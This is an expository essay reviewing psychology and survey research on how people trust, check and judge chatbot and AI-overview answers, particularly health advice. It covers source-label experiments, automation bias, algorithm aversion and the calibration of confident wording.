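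The same reasoning misleads people when they apply it to a chatbot. If vague answers show that a speaker lacks evidence, a reader who applies Grice's maxim will take an exact answer as a sign of knowledge. But as Kalai and colleagues showed, developers often train models in ways that reward guessing, so a model may name a town, a date or a thesis title with no good basis.

The communication researcher Timothy Levine set out truth-default theory in a 2014 paper of that name. In Levine's account, people presume that others are honest, usually without considering that they might be lying. People may start to doubt a speaker when the speaker seems to have a motive to lie, acts shifty, or contradicts themselves or known facts, or when someone else warns them. If the doubt is strong enough, they become suspicious and look for evidence. Otherwise they go back to believing. Levine thinks this works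 well because most people rarely lie, and easy communication is worth being fooled occasionally.

Truth-default theory is about honesty, which limits how far it applies to LLMs. A model that invents a thesis title isn't lying in the ordinary sense, so a user who correctly assumes that nobody is trying to deceive her could still be wrong to accept the title.

*Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), by Dan Sperber and colleagues, offers a rival account. It argues that communication would not have lasted if listeners were easy to mislead, because they would have gained too little from it. People therefore have mental checks on what others tell them, which assess whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning and whether the content is believable, chiefly by how well it fits with what the listener already believes. Sperber and colleagues accept that listeners must trust a speaker provisionally to understand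 her, but they deny that understanding her means believing her. They compare listeners to pedestrians on a crowded pavement, who can walk without worrying about collisions because everyone stays slightly watchful.

Sperber and colleagues also cite experiments in which three-year-olds preferred to learn from people who had been accurate before, which is hard to reconcile with Reid's view that children's trust is unlimited. And they dispute well-known experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, in which participants read statements about the meanings of unfamiliar words and learned whether each was true or false. When interrupted, participants tended to remember false statements as true. Gilbert concluded that people believe a statement first and reject it only with further effort. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants knew nothing relevant to the statements and had no reason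 to care about them, so nothing prompted them to be vigilant. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar drug may also lack relevant knowledge, but she has good reason to care whether the answer is true.

### Cues for doubt in a chatbot's answer

Levine and Sperber disagree about whether people are always slightly on guard, but on both accounts a reader needs some cue to start doubting. Chatbot answers contain few of the cues that make people doubt each other.

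A chatbot has no obvious motive to mislead anyone about ibuprofen. Gulati and Oliver stress that the company behind it has commercial interests, but those interests would seldom favour one dose over another, and the reply doesn't reveal them. A user is more likely to think about motives when asking which phone to buy.

Chatbot answers also largely lack hesitation. A friend who is unsure of a dose may pause or trail off, but text on a screen has no tone of voice. A chatbot can write "I'm not certain", but that wording may not match the model's internal signals of uncertainty. Losing these spoken cues probably matters more for mistakes than for lies. In the experiments Levine reviews, people correctly told lies from truths only about 54% of the time, so a speaker's manner helped them little. A friend's pause before naming a dose is a better clue that she doesn't know it than her manner is that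 she is lying.

A single reply also rarely contradicts itself. Contradictions are easier to find by comparing replies. The DeepSeek model, for example, gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, but a user would see this only if she asked more than once. She might also notice that an answer conflicts with something she knows, but people tend to ask about things they don't know.

Reputation is the cue chatbot users are most likely to have. Many have heard that chatbots can make up answers, and many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. But the same notice appears under right and wrong answers, so it gives users a slight reason to doubt every answer without helping them tell which ones are wrong. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that detailed warnings lowered trust without making people more confident about when to rely on an LLM.

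In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded when people looked for a second source. Each of 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the page. Three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong. One question asked which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot answered Asian elephants. A button beside each answer opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded the pages people visited.

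Participants were no more likely to consult another source when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. This shows that a plausible error on an obscure subject may not make people suspicious. It doesn't refute Sperber and colleagues, since the researchers chose plausible wrong answers and few people know the history of mirror tests. Participants were more likely to open non-AI pages when they rated a question as hard for the chatbot, but they gave that rating after answering, when their searches might already have exposed a mistake.

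The largest differences were between people. 82 participants opened at least one non-AI page on each of the six questions, and 63 never opened any. When the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the answers, 19 described trusting chatbots by default. One wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". Another 31 described *distrusting* chatbots by default, and the rest didn't mention a general attitude. Trust by default was therefore far from universal among these participants, though being given a search button and asked about trust could have prompted doubts that they wouldn't have had at home.

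Yazan and colleagues also found that people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check the answers. The researchers treat this trust as something participants brought with them, but they measured it after the six questions. Participants who looked things up had more chances to discover that the chatbot was wrong half the time, so some of them may have lost trust because they checked.

### What people say about chatbots

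Surveys show that chatbots are widely used and have a good reputation among people who use them for health. About half of US adults (49%) have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center figures reported for ABC News by Guskin and Schreier (2026) in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. Of these users, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% unhelpful.

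People seem to know that information can be helpful without being accurate. Pew Research Center's *Users of social media and AI chatbots for health information* (2026) describes an earlier survey in which only 18% of people who got health information from chatbots called it highly accurate, while 23% called it not too accurate or not at all accurate. Among those who got information from health care providers, 65% called it highly accurate, as did 48% of those who used major health websites. Chatbots did better on convenience, which 48% of their users rated highly.

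Other figures look more favourable. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to give reliable health information. The difference is partly due to wording. Someone who thinks chatbots are fairly accurate can report a fair amount of trust without calling them highly accurate. Most people who trust these systems at all report moderate trust. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, 53% of those who had seen the AI summaries above search results had at least some trust in them, but only 6% had a lot.

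KFF also asked users whether they had turned to AI because they felt its information was as reliable as a health care provider's. This was a major reason for 18% and at least a minor reason for 65%. Far more users (65%) gave wanting quick information or support as a major reason. *Consumer and Patient Health Information Seeking With Generative AI Tools* (Alon and Levkovich, 2026), a review of 27 studies, similarly found that convenience and clarity attracted people to these tools. Doubts about credibility, which appeared in 13 of the studies, were the most common barrier.

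People who use chatbots more think better of them. In the Pew data, 45% of people who often got health information from chatbots called it highly accurate, compared with 13% of less frequent users. In KFF's poll, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it for health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. Good experiences may build trust, but people who already trust chatbots are also more likely to use them, and disappointed users may stop. A single survey can't separate these explanations.

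Frequent users are also more confident that they can spot errors. A May 2026 poll by KFF (2026) measured this confidence but did not test whether it was justified. Among people who used AI for health information at least monthly, 69% were confident they could tell true from false in what chatbots told them, compared with 51% of those who used it occasionally or never.

### How often people check

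People who trust chatbots only moderately may still not check the answers often. Yun and Bickmore (2025) asked 297 online workers how they used health information from the internet. Of the 63 who had used LLM chatbots for it, 12 (19.4%) had cross-checked what they found and 30 (48.4%) had followed the advice. (The percentages are out of 62, so one person apparently didn't answer.) Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media, although people reported similar trust in all these sources.

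The 19.4% alone is weak evidence of blind trust. If these users had skipped checking because they trusted chatbots more than other sources, they should also have followed the advice more often, but they followed it less. Some may have asked out of curiosity and done nothing with the answer. The sample is also small, so sampling error alone would allow a true rate of checking from about 11% to 31%.

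KFF's survey gives a very different impression, since 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider. But the question also counts people who followed up for reasons other than checking the AI's answer. Many users had turned to AI before deciding whether to see a provider, and others may already have had an appointment.

Browsing records don't depend on people's memory. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary, which Google calls an AI Overview. People clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits to these pages. This is a slight undercount, because the study tracked only the first three sources that each overview cited. People clicked on an ordinary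 search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They also ended their browsing session more often when there was an overview (26% of visits) than when there wasn't (16%).

These comparisons could partly reflect the kinds of question that produce overviews. To address this, Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran an experiment, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 people to use a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews without leaving a gap on the page. On searches that would normally show an overview, people who saw it clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't, so the overviews reduced clicks by about 38% (39.8% in the economists' later ProMarket article). People whose overviews were removed were just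 as satisfied with their searches.

### When not checking is a sign of trust

People can click less without checking less. Before AI summaries, they usually had to open a page to get an answer, and someone who simply believed the first result had checked nothing. If that person now believes the AI overview instead, they click less but are no less careful.

People can also check a chatbot's answers without following the links it gives them. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the chatbot's answers included links to its sources, and 136 of the 199 participants opened at least one non-AI page. Only 1% of the non-AI pages they visited came from the chatbot's links, so counting clicks on cited sources would have missed nearly all their checking.

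People don't always check information they distrust, and social media is the clearest example. Among people who get health information there, 7% told Pew Research Center that it was highly accurate and 47% that it was not too accurate or not at all accurate. Yet in KFF's May poll, only 36% of people who used social media for health information regularly followed up with a doctor to verify it, and 35% regularly consulted another online source. Many presumably doubted a post and scrolled past it without checking.

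Attitudes to AI may explain part of the drop in clicks. Agarwal and Sen found some evidence that overviews reduced clicks more among people who were comfortable with AI tools, as one would expect if trust were involved. But they also found some evidence of a larger reduction among older users, and in Pew's survey only 12% of people aged 65 and over found AI summaries extremely or very useful, compared with a quarter of adults under 30.

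When a user doesn't check an answer, how much trust that implies depends on how much harm an error would do and how hard it would be to catch. Suppose she thinks the answer has probability *q* of being right, she would lose *L* by acting on a wrong answer, checking takes *c* in time and money, and a check would catch an error with probability *d*. Checking is worthwhile if (1 − *q*) × *d* × *L* exceeds *c*. If she weighs these things sensibly and still doesn't check, *q* must be at least 1 − *c*/(*dL*).

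People can accept a chatbot's answer without regarding it as an expert if checking isn't worth the trouble. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what year a film came out, to settle a friendly argument. A wrong answer would cause her a little embarrassment, equivalent to losing perhaps a dollar. Looking it up would take 20 cents' worth of her time and would catch an error nine times in ten. She has no reason to check if she is at least 78% sure of the answer, so not checking shows only modest trust. People can also have good reason not to check when the stakes are higher, if checking is difficult. In KFF's March poll, 19% of people who used AI for health advice said a major reason was that they couldn't afford to see a provider. If a visit costs $150 and would also catch nine errors in ten, and a mistake would cost $500, a patient who is only 67% sure of the chatbot's answer may sensibly skip the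 visit.

Yazan and colleagues made checking easy by putting a search button next to every answer, but 63 people still didn't open any non-AI pages. A wrong answer cost them at most ten pence, so the low stakes may partly explain why they didn't.

Low stakes and difficulty cannot explain every case. In *Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI through the Health Information Journey*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe how one of them searched for "diet for gallstones" after doctors diagnosed him with gallstones and told him to watch his diet. He got an AI summary of a diet that would supposedly get rid of them. The summary cited an article from the Mayo Clinic, a well-known American hospital group, but the article described the remedy as ineffective and risky.

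Suppose another patient reads that summary and starts the diet without opening the article. If a mistake would do her $500 worth of harm and opening the link would take 50 cents' worth of effort, not checking makes sense only if she is about 99.9% sure the summary is right. The stakes are not low, and she could check the article in a minute. So either she trusts the summary almost completely, or she never considered whether to trust it, which is default trust. However, she may be trusting the Mayo Clinic rather than the AI, because the summary names the clinic and she may have thought it recommended the diet.

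## What people believe about machines as advisers

Someone may follow a diet from an AI summary because she believes a computer has read everything and has no reason to mislead her. Someone else may reject the same diet because he thinks a computer can't know what it is like to be ill. Psychologists studied both reactions long before chatbots existed, and they use four easily confused terms for them.

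### Four terms for reactions to machines

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's prompts instead of staying watchful oneself. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, in research on aviation. In a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, volunteers with an automated aid that was usually right were more likely than volunteers without one to miss events that the aid failed to flag. They also followed some of the aid's wrong prompts even though reliable instruments contradicted those prompts. The term describes errors that people make when they could have used other information, and people can make these errors without liking or admiring the machine.

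Chatbot researchers sometimes use the term "automation bias" more loosely. Bouyzourn and Birch apply it to their finding that students' overall trust in ChatGPT correlated most strongly with their confidence in its ability to give references, which it often got wrong. But a correlation between two ratings doesn't show that any student accepted a false reference over better evidence.

Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over a machine's even when the machine is more accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, traced it to seeing the machine make mistakes. In their first study, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. Participants first saw feedback on 15 of their own predictions, 15 of a statistical model's, both or neither. They then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would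 determine a bonus of up to $10. Across five studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had seen neither forecaster perform chose the model more often than the human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that researchers often cite this work as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms. The distrust appeared after participants had seen the model make mistakes. Chatbot users often don't meet that condition, because they may never find out that an answer was wrong.

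Logg and colleagues found the opposite preference, which they named algorithm appreciation. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, told them that the answer might be 163 pounds, and let them guess again. They told half the participants that the figure came from an algorithm and the other half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm averaged those guesses. People moved 45% of the way towards the algorithm's figure but only 30% of the way towards other people's. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would typically have gone up to 152 when the figure was credited to an algorithm and 149 when it was credited to other people. The two average shifts were 0.42 standard deviations apart (Cohen's *d*).

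This preference weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Aversion to algorithms and appreciation of them are therefore compatible. People may prefer an algorithm's estimate to a stranger's until they see the algorithm make a mistake, and still trust their own judgement more than either.

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed that people use a mental shortcut, the machine heuristic, which could lead them to either prefer or avoid a machine's advice. In its positive form, people assume that machines are accurate and objective, which should make them welcome a computer's advice on tax. In its negative form, they assume that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements, which should make them doubt a computer's advice on a marriage.

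*AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis by Xin Qin and colleagues, covered 163 studies and more than 80,000 people, according to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025). In one analysis in its supplement, people slightly preferred AI when it seemed capable and the task didn't seem to call for personal treatment (*d* = 0.20). When AI seemed just as capable but the task did call for personal treatment, they preferred humans (*d* = −0.36). They preferred humans most strongly when AI seemed less capable and the task was impersonal (*d* = −0.70). The articles the meta-analysis lists go up to 2022, and many are about robots and hiring software, so they provide little direct evidence about chatbots like ChatGPT. A request for medical advice could fall into any of these groups, depending on whether the patient sees it as a factual question or wants someone to consider her particular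 case.

### Changing only the label

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) isolated the effect of a source label by showing all participants the same four short exchanges about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT drafted the answers and a physician edited them. The researchers told participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI chatbot, or a doctor working with AI.

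In the first study, of 1,050 people, those who saw the "AI" label rated the advice as less reliable (*d* = 0.28) and less empathetic (*d* = 0.27) than those who saw the "doctor" label. Both effects are small. A randomly chosen person from the "doctor" group would rate the advice as more reliable than a randomly chosen person from the "AI" group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. The label didn't affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

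A second study of 1,230 people in the UK found the same pattern, and the AI label also made people less willing to follow the advice (*d* of at least 0.31). In both studies, advice attributed to a doctor working with AI did no better than advice attributed to AI alone. But when participants in the second study could save a link to the service that had supposedly given the advice, 19.3% of the "doctor" group and 18.5% of the "AI" group did so. With 410 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of a few percentage points. Saving a link is also a better sign of curiosity than of willingness to take medical advice.

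In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) ran a similar experiment with 1,502 US adults in July 2025. Each participant read advice on cholesterol, chest pain and egg freezing, which the researchers attributed to a nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. On the first two topics, the advice averaged 3.53 out of 5 for credibility when attributed to the nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. Describing the AI as a medical specialist did not make its advice seem more credible. Based on the positive machine heuristic, the researchers also expected people to see the AI sources as less politically biased than the nurse on egg freezing, but they found no such difference. The typical participant saw no bias in the advice, so there was little perceived bias for the heuristic to reduce.

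These studies compare AI with a health professional. Much of what people read online has no named author, so other researchers have compared an AI label with no label. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports an experiment in which 3,861 British adults read a news article about universal basic income. Half of them saw a note at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It also reduced interest in the policy, but not support for it.

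König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, added a similar note to short texts about nutrition. Among 774 German adults, trustworthiness averaged 5.21 out of 7 with the note and 5.38 without it, a nonsignificant difference. But many readers missed the note. Of the 383 people who were shown it, 159 (41.5%) later said the text had named a source, and only 135 (35%) correctly identified that source as AI. If the note lowered trust by 0.28 standard deviations among that 35% and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be about 0.10, and König and colleagues found 0.14. Their result is therefore compatible with a modest effect on people who notice the note, although those who noticed it did not give reliably lower trust ratings than the others.

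Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, with its factual errors corrected. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote it, told others that a human policy expert did, and gave the rest no author. The arguments moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference to this or to how accurate people thought the argument was. Inattention can't explain the result, because 92% of those who saw a label believed it.

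| Study | People | "AI" compared with | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reis and colleagues, study 1 | 1,050 | Doctor | Reliability lower (*d* = 0.28) |
| Reis and colleagues, study 2 | 1,230 | Doctor | Willingness to follow lower (*d* of at least 0.31) |
| Landrum and colleagues | 1,502 | Nurse | Credibility lower by 0.32 (ChatGPT) or 0.40 (AI nurse) out of 5 |
| Wang and colleagues | 3,861 | No label | Accuracy lower by 0.16 on a five-point scale |
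| König and colleagues | 774 | No label | Trustworthiness lower (*d* = 0.14), not significant |
| Gallegos and colleagues | 1,601 | Policy expert | Persuasion lower by 1.0 point in 100, not significant |
| Gallegos and colleagues | 1,601 | No label | Persuasion higher by 0.1 points in 100, not significant |

The AI label looks most harmful when it is compared with a doctor or nurse label. Part of the apparent penalty for AI may therefore be a bonus for health professionals, as Shekar and colleagues' results with different labels also suggested. Studies that report only the gap between the two labels can't separate the penalty from the bonus.

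The penalty may also be shrinking. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 effects from 76,142 people over two decades and found an average aversion to AI of *d* = −0.21. The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years, particularly for judgements of competence and performance. However, Landrum and colleagues found that people still preferred health professionals in the summer of 2025.

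### Why the text scores well and the label does not

When people don't know the source, they often rate AI text at least as highly as a professional's. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes further studies in which people preferred AI-written answers or advertisements, but less so once they knew the source. These results are consistent with the label studies, because an AI answer could gain half a point for its writing, lose a third of a point for its label, and still be rated higher. It is harder to say whether the writing or the label matters more when people use a chatbot, since they know the source and can also read the answer.

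People may judge advice mainly by its text and adjust only slightly for the label. If so, changing the text should affect them more than changing the label. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, reading the argument moved people about ten points, and switching the label from human to AI reduced that effect by about one point. Landrum and colleagues compared advice that matched common expectations with accurate advice that did not, such as eating full-fat dairy to lower cholesterol. The expected advice scored 0.34 points higher for credibility, which was about the same as the difference between the nurse and AI sources. The content mattered more than the source when readers judged whether the patient should follow the advice. These results support the idea that people trust advice because of its text, but they don't show that the trust is well founded, since both kinds of advice were accurate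 and readers still found the expected kind more credible.

A label may also remind people of reservations about AI that they would not otherwise apply. If so, its effect should depend on whether people notice it and what they take it to mean. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment on news headlines whose researchers suggested that readers took "AI-generated" to mean that no human had supervised the work. That can't explain Reis and colleagues' results, because their participants marked down AI advice even when a doctor had supposedly revised it. Wang and colleagues expected the label to do more damage if they first told people how generative AI works and that news organisations increasingly use it. It did less, perhaps because AI-written news then seemed more normal. Even if labels do call up people's reservations, telling people about AI does not necessarily strengthen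 them.

The setting may also affect trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes research in which people distrusted AI-written text when they believed it was mixed with human-written text. In a chatbot window, every answer comes from AI, so people have no reason to suspect one more than another on that basis. But participants in Reis and colleagues' and Landrum and colleagues' experiments each saw only one kind of source and still rated AI lower, so the lower ratings don't depend on mixing the two.

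People may also say they trust AI less but act on its answers anyway. If so, labelling advice as AI should lower its ratings without changing behaviour. Reis and colleagues' results on saved links fit this prediction, as does Wang and colleagues' finding that the label lowered perceived accuracy but not support for the policy. Landrum and colleagues' results are also consistent with it. ChatGPT was rated lower than the nurse by 12% of the scale's range on competence, 8% on the credibility of its advice, and 5% on whether the patient should follow it. However, the last of these measures is still an opinion about what a fictional patient should do. The meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues is evidence against the prediction, because AI did better on measures of attitude than on measures of behaviour.

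The evidence best supports the view that people respond mostly to the text of the advice. People's ratings may plausibly differ from their behaviour, but none of these label experiments measured what people did when a wrong chatbot answer could leave them worse off. To test this properly, researchers would need to vary the label on the same advice, let people make a decision with real consequences, and compare their decisions with their ratings.

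### A second opinion from an AI

People may also use an AI's answer to judge a human expert. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment by Sundar, Cheng Chen and colleagues. They recruited 135 US adults for a short online session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, and offered a second opinion from the AI assistant CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

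When CareBot agreed with the doctor, participants found the doctor's recommendation more credible. When it disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier. Both effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex humanlike. Disagreement created the most uncertainty among those who believed that machines are more accurate, objective and precise than people, a belief called the positive machine heuristic. The study compared an agreeing AI with a disagreeing one, so a second human doctor might have had a similar effect. The sample was also small for detecting differences between kinds of people.

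A patient may rate AI advice below a doctor's and still become less sure of her doctor when the AI disagrees, because she only has to think the AI might be right. Label studies miss this effect. Consulting AI does not necessarily improve a doctor's standing either. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor's competence at 3.85 when the description did not mention AI and 3.66 when it said the doctor used AI for diagnosis. Willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.16. Doctors who consult AI may therefore lose some trust for using it and more if it contradicts them.

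### Who trusts AI more

Like the people in the Pew and KFF polls, the students in Bouyzourn and Birch's survey trusted chatbots more if they used them more. Those who used ChatGPT more than once a week gave it an average trust rating of 3.43 out of 5, compared with 2.85 for those who used it less often. But students who said they understood how LLMs work trusted it less than those who did not or were unsure (3.06 compared with 3.35). This is weak evidence about AI literacy, the knowledge and skill needed to use AI well, because the difference was barely significant and students reported their own understanding instead of being tested on it. Still, it suggests that using a chatbot often may raise trust and understanding it may lower trust.

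Experience with AI may not create trust in AI specifically. In Landrum and colleagues' experiment, people with more experience of generative AI rated all the sources as more competent, including the human nurse. Perhaps they were more comfortable with health advice on a screen, or gave higher ratings in general. Gallegos and colleagues found no sign that experience with AI, education or prior knowledge of the policy changed the effect of the label, but older participants reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

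General attitudes to AI and medicine matter too. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) cites work by Schilke and Reimann, who found that people with more positive attitudes to AI lost less trust when they learned that someone had used it. Landrum and colleagues found that people who were more sceptical about medicine, as measured by statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do", tended to think the AI nurse more competent. The correlation was weak (*r* = 0.18) and did not appear for ChatGPT. An AI presented as a medical specialist might therefore appeal to some people because it isn't a doctor.

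Knowledge of the subject can help people notice where advice comes from. In König and colleagues' study, the odds of correctly naming AI as the source rose by about 15% with each extra point on a nutrition quiz and by 14% with each extra year of education. Readers who knew least about nutrition, and so were least able to spot a mistake, were the most likely to miss the label.

Knowledge also helps people judge the advice itself. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, psychiatrists rated summaries meant to support decisions about treating depression. Correct summaries averaged 3.60 and incorrect ones 2.95. That gap is about three times the one Shekar and colleagues found when lay readers rated accurate and inaccurate AI answers, though the tasks were different. Psychiatrists who were more familiar with AI tended to give lower ratings to summaries they believed AI had written, but they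 were no better at telling correct summaries from incorrect ones. Very few of the psychiatrists knew much about AI, so the study could easily have missed a benefit from familiarity.

Expertise can also make people too reluctant to take advice. In Logg and colleagues' research, people who make forecasts professionally gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, which made their estimates less accurate.

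## Fluency, length and confident wording

Readers seem to respond more to the text of an answer than to the label on it. This is partly because of what the answer says, but its readable prose and confident wording could also make it seem true.

### Ease and assurance

Processing fluency is the ease with which someone reads and understands a text. People often don't notice why a sentence feels easy, and may take the ease as a sign that the sentence is true. In 1999 the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People were more likely to call a statement true when its colour made it easy to read.

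The confidence heuristic is the rule of thumb that a speaker who sounds sure is probably knowledgeable. In a 2004 study by the psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone, people compared two imaginary financial advisers who estimated the chances that various shares would rise. They preferred the adviser who gave more extreme estimates and judged him more knowledgeable, even though he was overconfident.

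Fluency affects how believable a claim seems, even when the reader doesn't think about who wrote it. With the confidence heuristic, readers judge how much the source knows by how sure it sounds. An easy-to-read answer can sound unsure, as in "It may be 400 milligrams, but I'm not certain," and a dense paragraph of pharmacology can sound completely sure. Confident wording might help explain why people preferred the LLM's harder-to-read legal advice in Schneiders and colleagues' study, but nobody measured how sure each answer sounded.

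Both shortcuts are reasonable with human speakers. People who understand a subject can usually explain it clearly, while those who are making it up tend to get muddled. People also usually have some sense of what they don't know, and those who are often confident but wrong lose credibility.

A confident tone is stronger evidence that an answer is right when the speaker uses it much less often for wrong answers than for right ones. Suppose a doctor and a chatbot are each right 80% of the time. The doctor sounds sure in 90% of her right answers and 30% of her wrong ones, so an answer she sounds sure of has a 92% chance of being right. The chatbot sounds sure in 98% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones, so its confident tone raises the chance only to 80.5%.

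Real chatbots may be closer to the second case. They write nearly everything fluently, and they learn their tone from human text and human preferences. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model learns how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. This goes too far if it means that a model has no usable information about its own errors. The best-known experiment on the subject found that the models had such information but their readers mostly didn't receive it.

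### What readers can tell from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) compared LLMs' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. The study used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for multiple-choice exam questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini for short-answer trivia questions.

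The researchers measured each model's internal confidence using the probabilities it calculates while producing text. For a multiple-choice question, they used the probability the model gave to the letter it chose, relative to the other three. For a trivia question, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true". Chatbot users don't normally see these numbers, and the participants didn't either.

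In the main experiments, 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. In the first set of experiments, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default. In the second, 179 people read explanations that the researchers had altered in length and in how sure they sounded.

Steyvers and colleagues used two measures to compare confidence with correctness. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence. In each band they take the difference between the average confidence and the proportion of answers that were right, ignoring whether it is positive or negative. They then average the differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

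ECE = Σ (number of answers in band ÷ total answers) × |average confidence − proportion right|

An ECE of zero means perfect calibration. The other measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means perfect discrimination between right and wrong answers.

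Suppose a reader rates 100 chatbot answers. She gives 60 of them a 90% chance of being right, and 36 (60%) are right. She gives the other 40 a 60% chance, and 20 (50%) are right. Her confidence is 0.3 too high in the first group and 0.1 too high in the second. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22.

Her AUC is calculated by pairing each of the 56 right answers with each of the 44 wrong ones, which makes 2,464 pairs. She rated the right answer higher in 720 pairs (36 × 20) and rated the two the same in 1,264, each of which counts as half. Her AUC is (720 + 632) ÷ 2,464, or about 0.55. She is far too confident, and her ratings barely help her tell right answers from wrong ones.

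The real readers were not much better, with an AUC of 0.59 or 0.60 on default explanations for all three models, while the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The table also shows the results for explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence.

| Model | ECE, internal | ECE, readers (default) | ECE, readers (matched) | AUC, internal | AUC, readers (default) | AUC, readers (matched) |
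|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The study found no good evidence that people who said they knew more about a topic did better than those who said they knew less. For GPT-3.5's answers, the two groups' AUCs were 0.60 and 0.58, respectively.

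### Changing how sure the answer sounds

In the second set of experiments, the altered explanations began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". For all three models, readers were much less confident in the "not sure" answers than in the "somewhat sure" ones, and less confident in those than in the "sure" ones. Readers therefore take account of expressed doubt, as the confidence heuristic predicts, but the default explanations expressed little of it.

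To see how matching a model's wording to its internal confidence would affect readers, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings of explanations that matched, such as "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was low. Readers' AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69.

These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the AUC averaged over every cut-off they tried is 0.65 rather than 0.69, which is still better than the 0.59 for default explanations. A further experiment with 81 people and a different way of rewording the explanations also found an improvement.

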